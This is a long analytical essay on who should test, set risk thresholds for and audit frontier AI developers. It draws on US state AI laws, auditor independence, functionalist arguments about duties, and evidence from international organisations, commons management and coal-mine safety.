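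The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to every company directly, not through a law. They give states a duty to protect people from human rights abuses by companies and give companies a separate responsibility to respect human rights. Companies have this responsibility whether or not their governments meet their own obligations. To fulfil it, a company should assess its effects on people's rights, act on the findings, track whether the action works and tell people what it has done.

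These steps are close to what the AI laws require, and a model that helped someone kill thousands of people would plainly affect the right to life. The principles therefore support the claim that a company can have responsibilities that no state has assigned to it. But their drafters chose the word "responsibility" because international human rights law generally doesn't bind companies, and no court enforces the principles directly.

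The American nuclear industry shows how much companies can do to regulate one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who can see whose plants are doing badly.

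Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why this worked. The utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere could shut down all of them, so each had a reason to care about the worst-run plant. They also answered to a federal regulator that could shut a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

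AI developers may be in a similar position, since a disaster caused by one model could bring harsh rules for all of them. But they compete directly for customers, unlike most utilities of the time, and a candid inspection by a rival's engineers could reveal how a model works. Peach Bottom also suggests that an industry body needs the backing of a government with the power to close a plant. An INPO for AI could add expertise and peer pressure to public regulation but would probably be a poor substitute for it.

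Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose another mixture in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that did not achieve the required outcomes.

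The scheme would bring in skills that governments lack and keep the choice of acceptable risk in public hands. Its weakness is that companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Where accidents are common, a government can detect lenient regulators by comparing accident rates. But a catastrophe might happen once in decades or never, and until one does, a careless regulator could have the same record as a careful one.

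California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, takes up part of this idea. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. An earlier version would have created a state commission to set both minimum standards and more demanding ones for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no such commission, and it doesn't require anyone to hire a verification organisation. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

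A developer might still want the assessment for use in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence under SB 813, though it doesn't settle the case. The strength of this incentive will depend on how often people sue and how seriously judges take the audits.

The newest arrangement is a pledge. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

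1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

This is a fairly complete design for one company. The same article reports that the accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, two signatories could both keep the pledge while testing for quite different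 things.

### Whether a company can police itself

Critics of direct duties object that a company can't police itself. A developer that finds a danger late in testing may have to choose between delaying a release and playing down the finding, knowing that its rivals may not wait. The people who decide may hold shares in the company. Test results are often ambiguous, so even people acting in good faith can easily believe the convenient reading. Anderljung and colleagues agree that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough, but consider it a useful first step that builds skills and habits a regulator can later use.

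The objection is right about voluntary pledges but weaker against laws, because a company can have a duty without judging its own compliance. An airline must report its own crashes, but it does not investigate them. Similarly, the AI laws require developers to test and secure their models, while governments decide which companies the law covers and which harms count, receive the incident reports, and impose the penalties.

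The state laws let the developer decide how much risk is too much, and the objection is strongest on this point. A developer that sets lenient thresholds can report honestly, obey its framework and still release a dangerous model. Enforcement can't correct this, because the developer has broken no rule. The EU's approach is better here, because the Commission can test a model itself and order changes. But the Commission needs staff who can recognise a bad threshold, and it often has to learn about the model from the developer.

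Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks on developers' claims. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies SB 315 as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as part of a wider shift from requiring companies to describe how they manage risk to requiring them to show that the process works.

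### When the developer chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, a large developer hires an outside firm with experience in frontier model safety to audit it each year. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to work on the company's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and disclosure, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

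To keep the auditor honest, the law bars either party from having a financial interest in the other, and bars the developer from making the payment or its size depend on the result. California's SB 813 has a similar rule on payment. From 2029, its companion law, AB 1405, will allow only auditors on a public register to sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature's digest of the final law doesn't mention that bar.

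These rules prevent the developer from openly agreeing to pay more for a good report. The auditor still has a reason to please the client, because SB 315 lets the developer hire another firm the following year. An auditor who hopes for ten years of fees could lose them by writing one harsh report, even if nobody ever mentions that risk.

This problem has occurred in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but the act put an independent committee of the board, rather than managers, in charge of hiring them. It also restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit and created a public body to inspect audit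 firms.

There is also good experimental evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

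The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. It also dealt with smoke, which an engineer can measure again with the same instrument. AI has fewer settled tests, and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model gives substantial help to an attacker. Repeating an AI audit would also be harder and more expensive. But ambiguous results give an auditor more room to favour a client, so the case for independent selection is at least as strong for AI as for smoke.

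An auditor the developer chooses and pays therefore only partly answers the objection. Such an auditor can catch a company that ignores its own procedures, particularly if the evidence is in writing, but is less likely to catch one whose tests are technically compliant but too easy. The Illinois audit also checks compliance, so the auditor may find that the developer faithfully applied a threshold that no outside expert would accept.

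States could fix much of this without creating a large agency. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a fee on developers and have a second team repeat a sample of their work. California's register and designation scheme could provide the list. The Senate's version of SB 315 already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law. Because the state sets that charge, a developer can't withhold it after an unwelcome finding. The main obstacle may be finding enough auditors who understand frontier models and don't hope to work for the companies that build them.

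### What developers say governments must decide

Developers don't claim that they should make every decision. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order calls for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that "effective safety frameworks should continue to be developed through democratic institutions", with advice from technical experts and the public.

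Companies have also supported some binding rules. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with AI companies' backing. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The Illinois law lets a developer follow a federal rule instead if the state finds it equivalent and it also requires independent audits. Even the White House accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

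One reason developers support legal duties is that a company can't bind its rivals. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework says that the company's use of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. A law binds every developer it covers, regardless of what the others do. Developers also have self-interested reasons to support a law, because one national standard is cheaper to follow than many state laws, and a company that already tests its models loses little when the law requires testing. Their support for a rule therefore doesn't show that the rule is strict enough.

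A better indication is whether a company would let a government stop a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. The Illinois law that companies backed in 2026 requires developers to explain their decisions and submit to audits, but it does not let the state block a release because a model is too dangerous.

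## The view that a list of functions cannot settle anyone's duties

The European Union and Illinois both provide for testing models, setting risk thresholds and enforcing the rules, but they divide the work differently between developers and the state. According to a fourth view, no list of functions could show which division is right. A logical argument for this view is that a claim about what a system needs doesn't identify anyone who must supply it. A political argument is that the people who write the lists and act on them have interests of their own.

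### Inferring a part from a working whole

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the classic version of the logical argument in *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959), though his subject was explanation, not duty. Biologists say that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood, and anthropologists explain ceremonies by what they do for the group. Hempel asked whether such statements really explain why the heart or the ceremony is there. Cummins reproduces the reasoning Hempel examined, which in simpler words is:

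1. The system works adequately under its present conditions.
2. It works adequately under those conditions only if something meets a certain need.
3. If a particular part were present, it would meet that need.
4. Therefore, that part is present.

It follows that something meets the need, but not that this part does, because another part might meet it instead. Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, identifies the error as affirming the consequent, the same mistake as concluding from a wet street that it must have rained. He adds that the premises don't make the part's presence highly probable either. Jackrabbits live in hot country and lose heat through their large ears, but dogs pant and people sweat, so we learn little about an animal's ears from knowing that it copes with heat.

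The same holds for a regime. Suppose a regime for frontier developers lasts only if someone checks whether members keep the rules, and it has lasted ten years. Then someone has been checking, but it could be a government inspector, an auditor, a rival company, or a group of employees who talk to journalists.

Adding the premise that only this part could meet the need would make Hempel's argument valid, but that premise is usually false. For example, surgeons have kept blood circulating with artificial pumps. As Cummins puts it, "one cannot deduce hearts from circulation", only that something circulates the blood.

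The philosopher Ernest Nagel replied that the stronger premise can be true if one describes the system precisely enough. As far as anyone knows, green plants can't photosynthesise without chlorophyll. A similar argument about AI is that only the developer can test a model before its release, because only the developer has the weights. But a law could require the developer to give a public institute access to them. Cummins also objects that the left kidney's function is to remove waste, yet a healthy person doesn't need the left kidney in particular, because the right one would be enough. If a developer and a public institute both test a model thoroughly, the regime may not need either of them in particular.

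Nagel came to doubt that his reply worked for the social sciences, where Merton's functional alternatives are easier to find. In a 1968 passage reprinted in *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, Merton calls functional needs "permissive, rather than determinant" of particular structures. They allow a range of arrangements, which other features of the society narrow.

Functional alternatives perform the same function but can have different side effects. Merton stressed that one practice can have several consequences, and can help some groups in a society while harming others. Rival developers could check one another's compliance competently, but they might use their visits to agree on lower standards. Government inspectors would avoid that problem, but taxpayers would have to pay for them. Someone has to compare these side effects, and knowing that the regime needs compliance checks doesn't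 help with the comparison.

Unlike hearts, institutions are usually created on purpose. Cummins accepts that describing what a sundial's pointer does can explain why the sundial has one, because someone put it there for that reason. However, the pointer is there because its maker believed it would work, and the founders of an audit body can hold such a belief and be wrong.

### The premises that are missing

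A price-fixing cartel lasts only if someone watches for members who secretly undercut the agreed price. This monitoring is plausibly a functional requirement, but nobody ought to do it, because the cartel ought not to last. Even a worthwhile system may have needs that no particular person is obliged to meet. A hospital may need a rare type of blood, but it doesn't follow that a particular person with that type is obliged to give it.

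An argument from a function to a duty therefore needs further premises. In the notation used earlier for functional requirements and duties, a valid version would be:

1. System S reaches end E only if someone performs task F.
2. S ought to reach E.
3. If S ought to reach E, and reaches it only if someone performs F, then someone ought to perform F.
4. If someone ought to perform F, then the actor whom assignment rule R selects ought to perform it.
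5. R selects actor A.
6. If A ought to perform F, then A must do X, for B, by time T.
7. Therefore, A must do X, for B, by time T.

A list of functions supplies only the first of these premises. For AI, E might be that no model helps anyone kill thousands of people, and F might be finding such a capability before release. If R selects the developer, X might be running certain tests and sending the results to a regulator, B, thirty days before release.

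Evidence about how regimes work can support the claim that a certain end requires a certain function, but whether a regime ought to reach that end is a question of value. Most people would agree that a regime ought to prevent mass killing. Fewer would agree that it ought to survive for its own sake, and Rosenau's and Parsons's lists are of functions needed for survival.

The principle that someone ought to do whatever a worthwhile end requires has exceptions. The only available means may be wrong in itself, such as reading every user's private messages. A necessary task may also achieve nothing because another necessary task will go undone. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagine a professor who is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but if he accepts he will keep putting it off, so they conclude that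 he ought to decline. Others disagree, since he could write the review if he chose. Similarly, in AI testing, a detailed study of how a model helps to make a weapon may do more harm than good if nobody is going to keep the results secure.

Even a sound argument of this form shows only what A ought to do. A has a legal duty only if someone with the authority to make law has enacted it.

### Whose needs are on the list

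The political argument concerns how people come to treat something as a need. Craig Murphy's *International Organization and Industrial Change* (1994) traced the history of world organisations from the mid-nineteenth century. Their tasks, as Ougaard summarises Murphy's findings, included setting industrial standards, managing conflicts over labour and farming, and strengthening states. Murphy connected these tasks with "allowing capitalist industrialism to expand across existing political boundaries". In Ougaard's reading, such needs have an effect only when an agent acts on them, and American interests and liberalism shaped the agent. Industry may well have needed wider markets, but that need could not determine which organisations people built or on whose terms.

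The Canadian political scientist Robert Cox also distrusted claims presented as above politics. In *Social Forces, States and World Orders* (1981) he wrote that "theory is always for someone and for some purpose". He later described the global economy as governed by a *nébuleuse*, or cloud, a loose network of influential people and agencies with no formal decision-making procedure. They develop a shared economic outlook and bring it into national governments' policies. Members of such a network could sincerely regard their list of functions as a technical document, because everyone they consult already agrees with it.

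The UN advisory body's list gives grounds for this suspicion. Two of its seven functions concern making national rules compatible and harmonising standards. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, asks what value this has apart from making rules predictable for multinational companies. A country might have good reasons to protect its citizens' data differently from its neighbours. Kaye also observes that the advisory body treats the concentration of power in a few companies and states as a basic problem, yet doesn't mention using competition law against it.

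Kaye's question has answers. A country without its own testing laboratories may gain a great deal from shared standards, and the advisory body says it wants to avoid gaps in accountability. But these are reasons to think harmonisation serves a particular end for particular people, and someone who only lists it as a function hasn't given those reasons.

In 1995 the Commission on Global Governance, an international group, listed matters on which states must pool their efforts, from keeping the peace to arresting drug traffickers. Ougaard argues that treating this list as more than "a political wish" requires assuming that something like a global state already has the function of securing everyone's survival and basic rights. He accepts that there is a strong moral case for such a list, but doubts that it explains what institutions will do. Merton provisionally assumes only that lasting practices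 do more good than harm either for society as a whole or for groups powerful enough to keep them going, by coercion or persuasion.

This criticism does not refute any particular item on a list. Insurers profit from fire regulations, but people who sleep in the buildings need them too. Murphy and Cox give a reason to ask who would lose if no one performed a function, and whether those people would also call it necessary. Testing whether models can help with biological weapons easily passes this check. Developing frontier AI jointly, which is on Ho and colleagues' list, may not pass, because its benefits depend on who gets to use the result.

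### Who authorises a company

A developer may be well placed to perform a necessary function and still lack the authority to perform it on other people's behalf. The UN advisory body worried that in many jurisdictions AI governance can amount to "self-policing" by the organisations that build and use AI. In the passage Kaye quotes, it says that even if those organisations act in good faith, self-policing does not encourage a long-term view of risk or the involvement of people with different interests. An honest company still answers to its owners and customers, and people who never chose to deal with it have no say. Kaye finds the body's interim report inconsistent here, since earlier it seems to welcome companies' efforts to regulate themselves.

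Authorisation matters more for some functions than for others. A developer needs no mandate to test its own model. Setting a risk threshold is different, because the developer is deciding how much danger other people will face. Verifying a rival's compliance also requires authority, since the rival can otherwise refuse access.

States can give private bodies this authority. Under the international convention on safety at sea, a country may have a private classification society, such as Lloyd's Register, inspect the ships that sail under its flag. The government must still guarantee that the inspection is complete and effective. The arrangement is imperfect because shipowners usually choose the society and pay its fees. But unlike a company's own safety policy, it gives people harmed by poor inspections a public authority to hold responsible.

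### Adding an assignment rule

Defenders of lists can accept most of this and reply that a list of functions, combined with a good rule for assigning them, can establish who must do what. A captain who lists the jobs for a voyage must then assign them, but the list is still useful.

Several rules could determine who must perform each function. Under the ability rule, the duty falls on whoever can perform the function best, so the strongest swimmer on a beach should go in after a drowning child. The contribution rule assigns the duty to whoever creates the risk, so a factory must clean up its own waste. The information rule assigns it to whoever has the best access to the relevant facts. The independence rule excludes anyone with a stake in the result, following the legal principle that nobody should judge their own case. Calabresi's rule, which places responsibility on whoever can avoid an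 accident most cheaply, draws on both ability and information.

The table applies each rule to three functions of a regime for frontier developers.

| Rule | Testing models | Setting risk thresholds | Verifying compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Developer, along with a few outside laboratories | Developer for estimating the risk; legislature or regulator for setting a limit that binds everyone | Regulator with powers to demand documents and punish refusal |
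| Contribution to the risk | Developer | Developer | Developer, at least as the one who pays |
| Access to information | Developer | Developer for what the model can do; public bodies for how well society could cope | Developer |
| Independence from the party checked | Outside tester | Someone who does not gain from the release | Outside inspector or auditor |

The rules agree most on testing, which the developer can do earliest and most cheaply. Independence is the only reason to choose someone else, and this conflict is fairly easy to manage because two parties can run the same test. The developer can test everything, and an outsider can repeat a sample and add tests the developer didn't expect.

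Thresholds are harder because setting one involves two questions. The first is how likely a model is to cause a disaster. This is a factual question, and the developer often has the best evidence about it. The second is how much risk of disaster people should have to accept before someone must hold the model back. Knowing how the model works gives nobody special authority to answer that question.

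Developers also can't control the total risk by each setting their own limit. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1 per cent chance per year that their models will cause a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, nearly ten times what each developer accepted. Only someone with authority over all ten can set a limit on the total, so the ability rule, which seemed to favour developers, favours a public body here.

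The contribution rule also gives an odd result for thresholds. It is attractive for assigning burdens, because it seems fair that those who create a risk should pay to reduce it. But setting a threshold is a power, and a developer that sets its own can choose one that suits it. Anyone who supports the rule because it is fair should want the developer to pay for the work of setting thresholds and someone else to make the decision.

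Nobody knows better than the developer whether its staff ran the required tests, but the developer isn't independent, because it is the party being examined. The best way to resolve this conflict between information and independence is for the developer to share its information with an outside inspector. The developer could have a duty to keep records, open them to the inspector and pay a fee, and the inspector could have the duty to verify compliance. The Illinois audit follows this division only in part, because the developer still chooses the auditor.

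Even when a developer hands over its information, an inspector will miss decisions that nobody wrote down, and each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft. For some checks, the inspector's more limited knowledge could outweigh the benefit of independence. This is less likely for verification than for testing, since an inspector can often confirm that a test took place without being able to design a better one.

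The rules for assigning duties also have weaknesses. If duties fall on whoever knows about a danger, a developer can avoid them by not looking. If they fall on whoever is most able, a company that builds a strong safety team acquires obligations that a careless rival escapes. Legislators can reduce both problems by basing duties on what an actor could reasonably find out or learn to do, rather than on what it already knows or can do. A requirement of independence excludes some candidates but does not determine which of the rest should have the duty. David Miller, in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), compares principles for deciding who should help people in need, including ability and causal contribution, and concludes that no single principle is adequate.

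One rule is unlikely to be enough for AI either. For example, a large developer might publish a model's weights, and a small firm might then train the model further on biology papers, which weakens its safeguards. The large developer is better able to test the new version but may not know that it exists, and the small firm, which knows what it changed, may have nobody who can judge the danger. Both contributed to the risk, and neither is independent. A sensible law might require the large developer to test how easily others can remove the safeguards before it publishes the weights, and require the small firm to notify a regulator and pay for an outside test before it releases its version. Both duties serve the same function, finding dangerous capabilities before release, but the reasons for dividing it this way come from what each company can do, what each knows, and what it is fair to ask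 of them.

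## Whether regimes that perform the functions last longer, and whether they are safer

Who should perform a function matters only if performing it makes a difference. According to Rosenau, performing the functions makes a regime last, but most people who want a regime for AI developers want it to prevent harm. No regime for AI developers is old enough to test either effect, so the evidence has to come from international organisations, communities that share forests and fisheries, and dangerous workplaces.

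### Why some international organisations outlive others

Of the 561 international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) have ceased to exist, according to a count cited by Debre and Dijkstra (2020) in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*. About half of those ended within twenty years of their founding. The rate was highest around the two world wars, and *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading factor.

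This only loosely fits Rosenau's first need, coping with external challenges. A war may destroy an organisation however well it copes, so a fairer test compares organisations that went through the same war. Forty-seven organisations existed on the eve of the First World War, and thirty-one were still operating after 1929. The survivors had about twice as many members on average as the others, and many did technical work, such as setting rules for international post and telegraphs. They may have survived because their work was as useful after the war as before it, rather than because they handled the crisis better.

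The commission that kept the lower Danube open to shipping is a clearer example of how performing a function might help a regime last. It had its own ships, police and courts, and it charged passing vessels, so it did not depend entirely on its members for money. It survived the First World War, but Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey lost their seats. It persisted in Easton's sense but hardly stayed "intact", as it would have to under Rosenau's wording.

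Debre and Dijkstra tested whether an organisation's design affects its survival. They drew a random sample, balanced by region and field, from 534 organisations and added a few prominent ones to make 150. By 2014, 36 of these had died without a successor, 16 had been replaced by a new organisation and 9 had become part of an existing one. The clearest predictor of death was the size of the secretariat. The estimates for 1945 to 2014 imply that the yearly risk of death for an organisation with more than fifty staff was about a ninth of the risk for a smaller one, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fiftieth to three-fifths.

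This supports Rosenau's claim that a system must procure resources, but the results for the other needs he lists are weaker. Debre and Dijkstra found that treaty clauses that make the rules easy to amend or let dissatisfied members leave had no detectable effect on an organisation's survival, although such clauses should help it cope with change. An organisation may have these clauses and never use them, so the finding counts against relying on the clauses more than against adaptability.

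The nearest measure of managing conflict scores organisations on mediation, arbitration and powers to coerce members. States were less likely to replace higher-scoring organisations with new ones, but these organisations did not have a clearly lower risk of dying outright.

Even the result for staff needs caution. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if the sources gave no sign of a large staff. If some of the failed organisations were large, the study exaggerates the benefit of size. States may also give large staffs to organisations they already intend to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra do not claim to have settled the direction of causation.

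A large staff can also keep an organisation alive out of self-interest. The political economist Susan Strange suggested that international officials have too much to lose from their organisation's death, including their pensions, to accept it without resistance. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, but it identifies twenty-one major organisations that have died since 1815.

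A regime for frontier developers would probably have few members, so a single departure could be fatal. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that some kinds of withdrawal do hasten an organisation's death, but that the departure of a region's dominant power can instead prompt reform or bring countries back. It is hard to say whether the same would happen if the leading AI company left, because the remaining companies would be competing against a company no longer bound by the regime's limits.

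### Organisations that last without working

Debre and Dijkstra count an organisation as alive if it has at least three member states, a secretariat and a full meeting at least every ten years. An organisation can easily meet this standard without achieving anything. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, therefore measured both whether organisations existed and whether they were working.

The study covers seventy international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which had a secretariat and aimed for freer trade among their members. For each year, Gray compared the members' actual trade with the amount expected from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared language, border or colonial history. Gray classified an organisation as alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as expected, and as a "zombie" if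 it was active but trade fell short. It was dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations did not list it or listed it as inactive.

About 52 per cent of the organisations counted as alive, nearly 38 per cent as zombies and about 10 per cent as dead. Someone who checked only whether they existed would have counted about 90 per cent as healthy, although roughly two-fifths of those were zombies. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body founded in the late 1980s, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take over its presidency. A summit in 2001 collapsed after Morocco's foreign minister stayed away, and the members did not meet in full again until 2012. A widely used dataset records the union as existing throughout this period.

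Zombie organisations survive without doing the work their founders gave them, so one cannot infer from an organisation's survival that it does that work. An AI safety body that still exists after ten years may have stopped inspecting anyone after two. Zombie organisations do not refute Rosenau, because his four needs concern survival.

Gray's measure can err in both directions. A useless organisation may be classed as alive because some other agreement raised trade above expectations. The measure can also miss valuable work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little to free trade but later developed what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping arrangements in Africa. Gray accounted for such changes of mission in further tests, and the main results held.

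Gray found that organisations were more likely to be working if their officials had real authority and their secretariat was in a city where skilled people would want to live. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees, which ranges from nothing in Brussels to 50 per cent in Freetown, Sierra Leone. The proxy is crude, since a poor or violent city could harm an organisation in other ways, but the finding suggests that good staff help organisations both survive and do their work.

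Organisations whose members had armed disputes with each other were more likely to be zombies in two of Gray's three main models, though not in the model that included both authority and location. One possible explanation is that members in conflict keep an organisation going by avoiding important issues. A regime for AI developers could survive in the same way, still meeting and publishing principles after it had stopped running tests that might embarrass a member.

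*Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) argues that counting only whether organisations exist misses inertia and gradual change. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record to judge whether it is alive, stagnating, changing or in decline. This could give early warning that a regime for AI was declining. It would not reveal a regime that had been ineffective from the start, because its activity would look steady. Detecting that would require an outcome measure comparable to trade, such as how often outside testers find dangerous capabilities that developers missed and whether anyone then fixes the problem.

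### Regimes that their own members run

Better evidence that particular functions work comes from communities that manage shared resources. Each boat in a fishery gains by catching more, but everyone loses if the fish run out. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed forests, fisheries and irrigation systems themselves, some for centuries. Many scholars had thought that only a government or a private owner could prevent overuse. Ostrom proposed eight "design principles" that the long-lasting communities appeared to share.

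Principles drawn from surviving communities may be misleading, because communities that failed might have followed them too. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 91 later studies by many researchers, including studies of failures. They took 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which principles were present. They also split three of the principles in two.

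The table, calculated from their counts, shows how many communities succeeded with and without each principle. The second column lists which of Rosenau's needs is closest to each principle.

| Principle | Nearest need in Rosenau | Successes when present | Successes when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | None | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | None | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
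| Rules suit local conditions | Cope with external challenges, in part | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Users' contributions match their benefits | Procure resources, in part | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | Frame goals and policies | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Someone monitors use and the resource | None | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | None | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
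| Penalties rise with the offence | None | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Keep members' conflicts from tearing the system apart | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Cope with external challenges, in part | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups belong to larger ones | None | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Communities did better with each principle than without it. The association was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for all but the last, which narrowly missed that threshold. This gives some support to Rosenau's list, particularly for settling disputes and deciding on rules together. But the strongest result is for monitors who are users or answer to them, and his list does not include monitoring. The review is more relevant to safety than the studies of how organisations end, because it measured whether communities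 looked after their forests or fish, not just whether their institutions survived.

For each principle, Cox and colleagues could use only the cases that mentioned it, between 22 and 63 of the 77. Researchers who know that a fishery has collapsed may look harder for what it lacked. The principles may also occur together, and because Cox and colleagues tested each one separately, they can't show how much each contributed.

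Causation can also run from the result to the function. One study of forests in the Kumaon Himalaya found that those with guards for more months of the year were in better condition. A later study of 95 community forests in India found the opposite, and concluded that villagers were hiring guards because their forests were already in poor condition. Comparisons of AI developers could mislead in the same way. If regulators inspect the most worrying companies most often, companies that are inspected more will appear more dangerous even if inspection makes them safer.

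A function can also exist only on paper. Critics of Ostrom's principles describe communities where powerful residents or officials have taken over meetings meant to let everyone help make the rules. Of three Indian communities whose rules included graduated penalties, only one applied them strictly, and only that one managed its forest successfully. Someone who relied on an AI regime's founding documents to assess it would miss such differences.

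Fisheries also differ from AI in who bears the harm. Fishers who break the rules belong to the group that suffers when the fish run out, so a monitor who answers to the fishers answers to the people who need protection. A monitor who answered only to AI developers would not answer to most of the people at risk. Ostrom's finding therefore doesn't support letting developers run their own inspectorate. The closer equivalent for AI may be an inspector who answers to the public, although the review did not test that arrangement.

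Farmers who share an irrigation canal deal with one another season after season and can build trust. In one Peruvian system, they water one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking what. AI developers are few enough to watch one another, but they keep their training methods secret and may gain a great deal by releasing first. Graduated penalties suit a farmer who takes too much water once, but they are much less suitable for a developer if its first serious violation could kill thousands of people.

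### Whether adding a function reduces accidents

The most direct way to test whether a function improves safety is to add it to an existing regime and compare the number of accidents before and after. American coal mining provides an example. Under a 1952 law, federal inspectors visited the larger underground mines every year and could order miners out if danger was imminent, but could not fine a company for breaking the safety rules. This regime lasted seventeen years without making mining noticeably safer. Federal figures imply that about 130 of every 100,000 coal miners died at work in 1950 and about 150 in 1969.

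An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in November 1968, and Congress passed a much stronger law the following year. The law required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine, made fines for violations compulsory and tightened the technical standards. Deaths rose at first, from 203 in 1969 to 260 in 1970. By 1977 they had fallen to 139, or about 60 per 100,000 miners, even though the workforce had grown by more than half.

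Enforcement probably contributed to the improvement, but these figures can't show how much. Surface mining, which is safer than underground mining, expanded over the same period. The later workforce figures also include office staff, which makes the rate look lower. And because the law increased inspections, introduced fines and tightened standards at once, comparing the years before and after can't separate their effects.

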